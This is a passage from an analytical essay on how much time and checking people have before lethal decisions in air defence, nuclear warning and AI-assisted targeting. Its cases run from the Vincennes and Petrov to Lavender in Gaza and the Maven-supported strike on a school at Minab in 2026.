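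Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship radioed warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. As the aircraft approached, a crew member reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show it was climbing steadily. Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. They reached it around 20 seconds later, killing all 290 people on board.

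Fogarty attributed much of this to stress and to what he called "scenario fulfillment". Once key members of the crew believed they were facing an F-14, they unconsciously made new information fit that belief. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. He wasn't in a gun battle at the time, which may explain why he reached a different judgement.

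Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, and a civilian code was available, but the crew had to work out what these meant. The display gave altitude as a number, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the previous number and compare. With a gun battle going on, an upward arrow on the display might have helped the crew more than another minute. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output, but that makes it sound as if the crew overruled a clear answer.

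### Flight 752

The evidence on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is weaker because Iran was investigating its own forces. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and expected the United States to retaliate. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards air defence unit shot down the Boeing 737 less than three minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

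According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had moved their mobile Tor launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules did not allow him to fire without an answer, but he fired anyway. A second missile reached the aircraft about 25 seconds after the first exploded.

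Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide and mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Hajizadeh was responsible for the unit and had an interest in making the deadline look forced on the operator. Ten seconds might be about right for a real cruise missile at close range. But the alignment error affected only direction, and the target's height and climb still looked like those of an airliner. The crew also had some time to reconsider between missiles.

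A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but said Iran had not properly explained it. Iran had kept its airspace open, and other airliners had taken off that morning. The decision to close the airspace for a few hours had no ten-second deadline, and closing it would have kept the airliner off the operator's screen.

The amount of time the crews had seems to have mattered less than what they could do with it. Rogers had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew but killed far more people. All the crews expected an attack and had no check that could have shown they were wrong. A proposed five-second minimum before a lethal decision would not have saved any of these aircraft.

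### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and shot one down. Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for another attack.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline from the Navy's investigation. At about 5 p.m. Greenwich time, American aircraft left to strike Yemen. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg lost Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and the strike group kept some of the returning jets in the air to defend it. People aboard the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as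 "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The first jet's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them and they ejected. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The second crew kept their hands on the ejection handle and saw the other missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. The crew of the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The watch officer responsible for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. This delay shows that a human on the loop can fail to intervene despite having the authority and time to do so.

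According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working that night. Investigators nevertheless blamed the captain, judging his decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him recover it.

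The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names the lack of training together, poor backup for the captain and poor cohesion across the group as causes. It does not mention the equipment, but the Navy later found the IFF fault on other ships. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the incident.

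Two more cases come from the 2026 war with Iran, and in both the shooter seems to have been another aircraft. On the morning of 2 March, a day after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, three American F-15Es were shot down over the country. All six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported a day later that people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the mistake was perplexing, since a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply is supposed to go and look at the other aircraft.

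Three Iranian pilots later took credit for the confusion, telling state television that they had flown two F-5 jets into Kuwait to attack an American camp (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Their story would explain why a Kuwaiti pilot was ready to shoot at jets, but it is also useful propaganda for Iran.

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that the Pentagon is adopting "incorrect targeting" as its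 standard term in place of "friendly fire". Investigators have not said what either pilot saw on his displays, so it is too early to say whether software contributed. If the early accounts are right, however, people made these mistakes while controlling the weapons themselves.

### The intercepts that nobody investigates

All these inquiries were held because something went wrong. When an automatic defence destroys a real missile, nobody spends months finding out whether the crew understood the track or would have approved anything the computer showed them. There is also no accident to investigate when an operator looks again and cancels a bad shot. The record therefore leaves out both the successes of automation and the occasions when people prevented its mistakes.

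The Patriot's rate of friendly fire in 2003 depends on whether one counts shootdowns or flights. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft. Allied aircraft therefore made up 18 per cent of the shootdowns, a rate that a report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A commander deciding whether to trust a launch needs the first rate, and a pilot judging her risk of being shot down needs the second.

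Even Patriot's reported successes are uncertain. The Army claimed a perfect intercept record in 2003. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), the analyst Victoria Samson objects that the Army's report documented 23 Iraqi launches and only nine intercepts. Patriots did not necessarily need to stop the rest, one of which blew up soon after launch, but the record is perfect only if they are left out. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush said Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, but congressional auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements.

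Automatic defences can also fail by not firing. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied by a stored value of 0.1 that was too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the clock was off by

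3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The system searched the wrong part of the sky for the missile, found nothing and did not fire. An operator with the power to veto a launch could not have helped, because the system never began one.

To judge whether human approval makes air defence safer, researchers need to know how often operators stop a wrong shot and how often they delay a right one until it is too late. Militaries could work out at least part of this from their system logs, including those of routine interceptions, but they rarely publish the logs. For now, researchers can learn a good deal from the inquiries about how these systems fail, but the inquiries are poor evidence of how often it happens. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, which suggest that the two shootdowns of 2003 were not the only times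 Patriot misidentified a friendly aircraft.

### A president's minutes

Nuclear warning allows more time than air defence, but more people have to act within that time. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. The table gives a rough timeline for a Russian attack on American missile silos. It broadly follows public accounts, such as those of the former launch officer Bruce Blair, but the exact minutes are illustrative.

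| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines |
| 4 | Warning officers report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 9 | The president is on the line and has heard the options |
| 21 | Last moment for an order that gets American silo missiles away in time |
| 30 | Warheads arrive |

The president's share is what remains after the warning and the launch procedure have taken theirs:

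30 − 9 − 9 = 12 minutes.

Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. If a submarine fired from closer in and its missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, the American silo missiles would be three minutes too late to escape, even if the president ordered their launch immediately.

This deadline is less strict than a ship's. The president has to decide before the warheads arrive, in 30 minutes, only if she wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. The United States carries more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find, and she could order them to retaliate hours later. If she waited, she would lose most of the silo missiles, and perhaps her life and her means of giving orders, but acting at once on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A government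 that planned to ride out an attack could give its president much more time without faster computers.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI can provide the extra minutes by analysing satellite and radar data more quickly, as some people hope. A system that is nearly always right can still raise a false alarm, and a single one could be catastrophic, so officers would have to check its output. If software cut the three-minute assessment in the table to 30 seconds and officers then spent four minutes checking it, the president would lose a minute and a half. These figures are invented, and Amoroso and colleagues do not measure the times. A faster first alert could still be useful if officers ran their checks at the same time. The Tornado case suggests keeping those checks separate from the alert, because software that combines data from every sensor into one answer could leave officers with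 nothing independent to compare it with.

### How people caught the false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected anything. It took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and by then the Air Force had begun sending up fighters. The president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board.

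On 3 June 1980 the number of incoming missiles on some screens changed without any pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no missiles. The warning centre constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Three days later the same fault caused another alarm. A call about one of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, in the night. Accounts usually date the call to 1979, but June 1980 fits better because the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning in Washington.

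The best-known case happened in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation. Then Oko, its satellite warning system, reported an American missile launch, followed by four more.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors the alarm was a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The last reason was the weakest at the time, because radars on Soviet territory could not have detected the missiles until several minutes later. Petrov also said he had been far from certain. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

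His reasoning about the five missiles stands up well. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a warning are the earlier odds multiplied by how much likelier that warning is in an attack than without one. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000, the satellites would detect a real attack 95 per cent of the time, and they gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. The odds after an alarm are

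(1/9,999) × (0.95/0.001) ≈ 0.095,

or a probability of about 9 per cent. Now suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, compared with half of all false alarms. Multiplying the odds by 0.01/0.5 brings the probability down to about 0.2 per cent. All these inputs are guesses, but they show how a person can rationally reject a warning from a system that is usually right, if she knows what a real attack ought to look like.

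In the American cases, the outcome depended more on procedure than on anyone's brilliance. Officers had separate sensors to check, rules that required them to check, and enough time to get the results. In 1980 common sense also helped, since the numbers would not have jumped about in a real attack. A six-minute check fits into a 30-minute missile flight, but it would take up much of the time before a submarine's missiles arrived.

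Petrov's own judgement mattered much more, but he may not have prevented a war on his own. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the alarm on as genuine, his superiors might have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing, or they might have panicked, given the mood that September. We cannot know what would have happened with a different officer on duty, though Petrov thought colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack.

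Selection bias has the opposite effect in nuclear warning. Inquiries into air defence mostly examine failures, whereas every known nuclear false alarm was caught. This makes the human checks look perfect, but a country that missed a false alarm might not have survived to investigate it. In the 18 months to June 1980, the American warning centre had about 150 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation, and four of them led to a higher state of alert. People have had plenty of practice at dismissing false alarms, but that practice could also lead them to dismiss a real one.

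### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also looked for a way to relieve the pressure on its leaders to decide within minutes. By the early 1980s its generals feared that American missiles fired from Europe or from submarines could kill the leadership before anyone ordered a response. The Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if that happened.

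Former Soviet officials have described how the system worked. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground. If they detected these and the links to the General Staff had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If those officers gave the order, special rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts the Soviet leadership rejected it.

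A reasonable argument for Perimeter is that automating retaliation gives a leader more time to judge whether a warning is real. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a strong reason to act on the first warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is dead, he can wait to see whether the missiles on the screen are real.

The argument against Perimeter is that its safeguards might fail together. A single nuclear accident or limited strike during a crisis could set off the sensors and cut communications at the same time, leaving a few junior officers underground with launch authority and very little information. Like the isolated Patriot crew, they would have to act on what their own equipment showed. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could not deter American leaders, though it may have calmed Soviet ones. In 2011 the commander of Russia's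 missile forces said the system was still in service.

### What states have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States.

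A month later, the US Congress included a related policy in its annual defence law, stating that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the major nuclear powers now seem to agree that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. But these states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot preparations for an attack or select responses. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, while the American wording of 2022 also covers actions that inform it. The Lima statement also has no means of verification. A president who had two minutes to accept the only option that software presented would still satisfy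 it. Perimeter would satisfy it too, since the officers in the bunker had to give the order.

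## Target lists in Gaza and Iran, where commanders set the pace

Commanders who plan to bomb buildings mostly set their own pace, unlike a president warned of incoming missiles. They decide how many targets to attack, how soon, and how many people will check them. Israel in Gaza from 2023 and the United States in Iran in 2026 both used software to draw up long target lists quickly. The question in both wars is how much people checked the listed targets before bombing them.

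### How software builds a target list

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with software. Maven is a decision-support system, so people formally make every decision to attack.

Its first job is data fusion, which means gathering what different sources report about one place into a single picture. Bloomberg's reporting, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the number of data inputs at more than 150. When sources agree, planners have good reason for confidence, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose a planner thinks a building is as likely to be civilian as military, and each source is nine times likelier to call it military if it really is. One source raises the odds to 9 to 1,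 or 90 per cent. Three independent sources raise them to

9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1,

or 99.9 per cent. If the second and third sources merely copied the first, the odds are still 9 to 1, and anyone who counts them separately will be almost certain on the strength of a single report.

In the next step, nomination, staff or software propose something as a target. For vehicles, this may depend on image recognition. According to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Current software is probably much better. A fixed building may not need image recognition, because it can enter the system with whatever label it already has in an intelligence database.

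The software then ranks the targets by how much they matter to the commander's plan and matches weapons to them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven for both tasks in Iran. Computers are well suited to matching because there are many options to compare. Ten aircraft can be paired with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways, and software can compare these by range, fuel and blast. But if a barracks has become a clinic and the software has only the old record, it will match weapons to the clinic as if it were still a barracks.

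Finally, people review the result. In American practice, the reviewers have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and "targeteers", the staff who develop targets.

The best-known estimate of how much labour Maven saves comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war that had some 2,000 staff. The corps made this comparison itself, measuring its performance in exercises against a wartime operation. Sensors and networks had also improved since 2003, so the software does not account for the whole saving. The 20 people still relied on others elsewhere to keep the intelligence databases up to date, and the comparison does not cover how many mistakes they made.

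The corps was aiming to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. With 20 people sharing the work, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. The officers described a system called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned which features known members had in common, such as their contacts and messaging groups, and looked for others who shared them. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

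According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were right. Commanders then let them treat Lavender's output almost as an order, without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so that check could catch the error when a woman was on the list. It could not reveal when Lavender had picked a policeman, a militant's brother or a man with the same name and nickname as a militant. If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

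The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. The rules may have required an independent examination of each target, but officers can skip a required check, and the testimony of six anonymous people cannot establish how many did.

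Longer reviews might not have prevented most of the civilian deaths. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 put more weight on Israel's rules about risk to civilians than on the length of reviews. It found that within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an order had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, far more than Israel had usually accepted in earlier wars. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had continued to follow the law.

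In 100 strikes on suspected low-ranking militants, a 10 per cent error rate would mean that about ten were aimed at the wrong person. With a limit of 20 civilians per strike, the rules would also permit the deaths of up to 2,000 bystanders, though many strikes presumably killed far fewer than 20. A reviewer who took 20 minutes over each name might have saved some of the ten misidentified people and those around them, but she would have had no reason under the rules to stop the other 90 strikes.

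Commanders also controlled the length of the list. Abraham's sources said that the score needed to mark someone as a militant was not fixed, and that their superiors kept pressing for more targets. With a lower threshold, the system identifies more militants but also mislabels more civilians, just as an analyst with a lower response criterion would.

The case for haste is strongest when the target may move. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and he might leave again before they finished a review. But they could have checked days earlier whether he was a militant. After the alert, they only had to find out whether he was still there and who was with him. By the officers' account, they often failed to do so, and bombs sometimes fell on a house after the man had left.

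### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff did not have to approve the targets at that rate. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says they assessed and approved them in a matter of days after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that planners had added hundreds of places to the lists of possible targets in the preceding weeks.

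Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data quickly and that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. People could have had that authority over every target and still have spent little time on each one, or lacked the information to reject it.

Accounts differ on how much of the list came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Both may be describing the same work, since identifying a point of interest is similar to suggesting a target.

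In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including working out how each one served the aims of the operation. Officials involved in a later Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this preparation to several minutes. No published account gives the time that people then spent reviewing each target.

### The school at Minab

On that first morning, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, is the fullest public account of how the strike happened.

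The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards navy base. Just Security reports that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when it gained a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building labelled as a military target.

At least one American analyst saw that the site had changed. In June, another Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), revealed that the analyst had recorded a remark about the changes in 2019, in a tool not connected to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

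The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. Congress's auditors said in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of places that American forces must not attack, so a planner who checks a target against them may be relying on the same outdated data twice. A former Pentagon official told the Daily Herald that the no-strike lists were well known to be out of date, and that work on updating them stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

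As war approached, the Revolutionary Guards' navy was high on CENTCOM's list because it could threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf. American intelligence had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, so the targets that were suddenly important were among those analysts had studied least. Staff entered the school into Maven under its old label, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

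Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the recommendation and remained highly confident in the label. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials could not say why. Palantir denies fault. It says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. That may be a fair account of the contract, but nobody was checking for stale records if the staff believed Maven was doing it and Palantir believed the staff were.

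Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. Staff now have more reason to expect Maven to catch such errors, so they need to know how many it misses.

CNN reported in July that the targeting databases had flagged many Iranian records as badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. It is unclear why staff were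 waiting for Maven to raise an alarm if these warnings existed. Perhaps the warnings did not appear in Maven, or the people who saw them were not the people relying on the software.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either. Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that CENTCOM later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials do not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

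Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials, and most of the many articles about Minab retell either Bloomberg's investigation or CNN's, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The officials also disagree about the role of AI. Those who spoke to Bloomberg partly blamed overreliance on it. Earlier, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people. Both accounts could be right, since relying too much on software is a human mistake.

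An official report could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released one. An Air Force general from outside CENTCOM submitted the findings in April, and CENTCOM kept them under review. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay the release until after the elections, while both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force it. On 22 November, The Atlantic still listed the reason for the strike among the things Congress and the public had not been told, according to *The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations sur la guerre*, a summary by Hezbollah's broadcaster, Al-Manar.

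A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published findings. It reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, has also been slow. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts established within a week that the US was responsible for the strike, but by early July nobody had ordered the deeper intelligence review that normally follows. One official told CNN that the separate investigation had replaced that review. Other sources said that CENTCOM had let the investigators interview only a handful of officers. Yet commanders still choosing targets could have learned from the interviews, and the war was still going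 on in December.

### What haste caused and what it exposed

The database error was years older than the rush to war. Analysts who looked at the building after 2019 had no deadline but left the wrong label in place. Haste can't explain why they didn't correct it, and neither can Maven, which became central to American operations only in the past year or so.

A similar mistake happened in 1999, without AI and in a campaign where approvals took an average of 14 days. On 7 May that year, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and had picked the wrong building. The databases meant to protect the embassy still listed it at its former address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target with colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

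Extra reviewers are most useful when they have different information. Four people who each independently catch half of all wrong targets will together miss only one in 16. But if they all read the same false label and have nothing to compare it with, they can all fail to notice that a target is a school. In the Minab case, Semafor reported, reviewers with old data had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with current ones. An extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to check a current photograph.

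Haste did more damage at the end, when staff had only days to approve more than 1,000 targets. They could not update all the records, and commanders were willing to go ahead with the old ones. If CNN's sources are right, the system had already detected that its information was out of date, but people were too rushed to act on the warning. Someone with a recent image and 20 minutes could probably have recognised the school by its football pitch and separate entrance.

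The cuts to the civilian-harm team are a separate cause. Hegseth made them before the war, and with one specialist left, even a slower campaign would have had little specialist review. But the cuts and the haste made each other's effects worse, because a longer target list needed more reviewers when CENTCOM had fewer.

Maven probably contributed by helping the staff produce more targets than they could check properly and by leading some of them to believe that the software was checking the targets. Having too many targets to check would have been a problem even if nobody had trusted the software too much.

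### How many reviewers would it take?

Reviewers keep up only if targets arrive more slowly than the team can clear them. If λ targets arrive each hour and each takes τ hours to review, the number of people working at any moment, n, must satisfy

n > λτ.

For 1,000 targets in 24 hours, λ is about 41.7 per hour. If each target takes 20 minutes, λτ is about 13.9, so the work takes 333 hours in total and needs a team of at least 14 people. If each takes 20 seconds, one person could finish the whole list in a single shift of less than six hours.

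| Review time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People working at any moment, over one day | People working at any moment, over five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 84 | 17 |

Keeping fourteen people on duty at all times takes 42 a day in eight-hour shifts, and more to cover breaks. It also leaves no slack. If targets arrive at random and some reviews run long, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of nearly three hours in the long run. Having two more reviewers on duty would cut that to less than five minutes. The difference matters for targets that may move, and reviewers will seem hopelessly slow to a commander who staffs only for the average workload.

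The last column of the table is more realistic for buildings, because staff can review them before the first aircraft takes off. Even if an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a targeteer each spent 20 minutes on every target, nine people working around the clock could finish in five days.

CENTCOM's old civilian-harm team could have given every target one 20-minute review without help. Its ten people, working eight hours a day for five days, would have had 400 hours, or 24 minutes per target. The one person left after the cuts would have had 2.4 minutes per target.

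The review also costs little compared with the weapons. At $200 an hour, 333 hours of review cost about $67,000, while a single Tomahawk costs roughly $2 million.

### Forced or chosen?

Given these sums, it is hard to argue that a military has to review fixed targets in seconds. But they hold only if any reviewer will do, and expertise may be scarce. If only five people know the area well enough to notice that a base has changed, they would need nearly six days of 12-hour shifts to get through the list at 20 minutes a target. Adding 40 people who don't know what to look for would speed up the reviews without making them much better.

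Some records also need far more than 20 minutes. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there. Updating the critical information required new satellite images and other intelligence, and took more than a year. A commander on the eve of a war with Iran could not have done the same for every old record just by hiring a few more reviewers.

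However, the commander could have attacked fewer targets on the first day. Analysts sensibly updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, but the fixed sites they had not reached could have waited. Instead, CENTCOM included a building with an old, unverified label in its first strikes.

Planners did have a military reason to strike so much at once. They hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, and a naval base left alone on the first day might launch boats or missiles on the second. Waiting carries a real risk, possibly to American lives, but that risk depends on what is in each building. Commanders could have attacked boats and launchers immediately and held back from buildings whose use nobody had confirmed for years, unless they had evidence that a particular building was about to play a part in the fighting.

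The collapse of negotiations left the staff only days to finish their work, but the United States chose when to attack and could also have waited. Waiting might have lost it the advantage of surprise or given Iran time to disperse its forces. Leaders can reasonably decide that those risks are too great, but they are then choosing to accept more mistaken strikes.

Fleeting targets, such as missile launchers, justify faster review and more staff on call, but they don't justify rushing the rest of the list. If 100 of 1,000 targets can move and the team spends two minutes reviewing each of those, the reviews take just over three hours of work, and the team can spend the rest of its time on the 900 that can't move.

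A commander who gives a small team a long target list can make any review seem too slow, and some writers argue that institutions will weaken human approval whenever it becomes the bottleneck. In experiments, people have accepted a machine's wrong advice, which is another reason to worry that a hurried reviewer may add little.

Planning can be much slower, as it was for Operation Midnight Hammer, the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at a third site near Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that one specialist began studying Fordow in 2009 and, with a colleague, spent more than 15 years on it. They studied its geology, ventilation shafts and construction, and helped develop the weapon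 to attack it.

Two people had already worked on Fordow for 15 years, so the president could give the final order at short notice without anyone having to guess what the site was. At that rate, 1,000 targets would require 30,000 person-years of work. The slow planning also did not settle how well the attack had worked. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that the strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to President Donald Trump's claim, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director.

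## Markets, simulations and wargames in which fast systems react to each other

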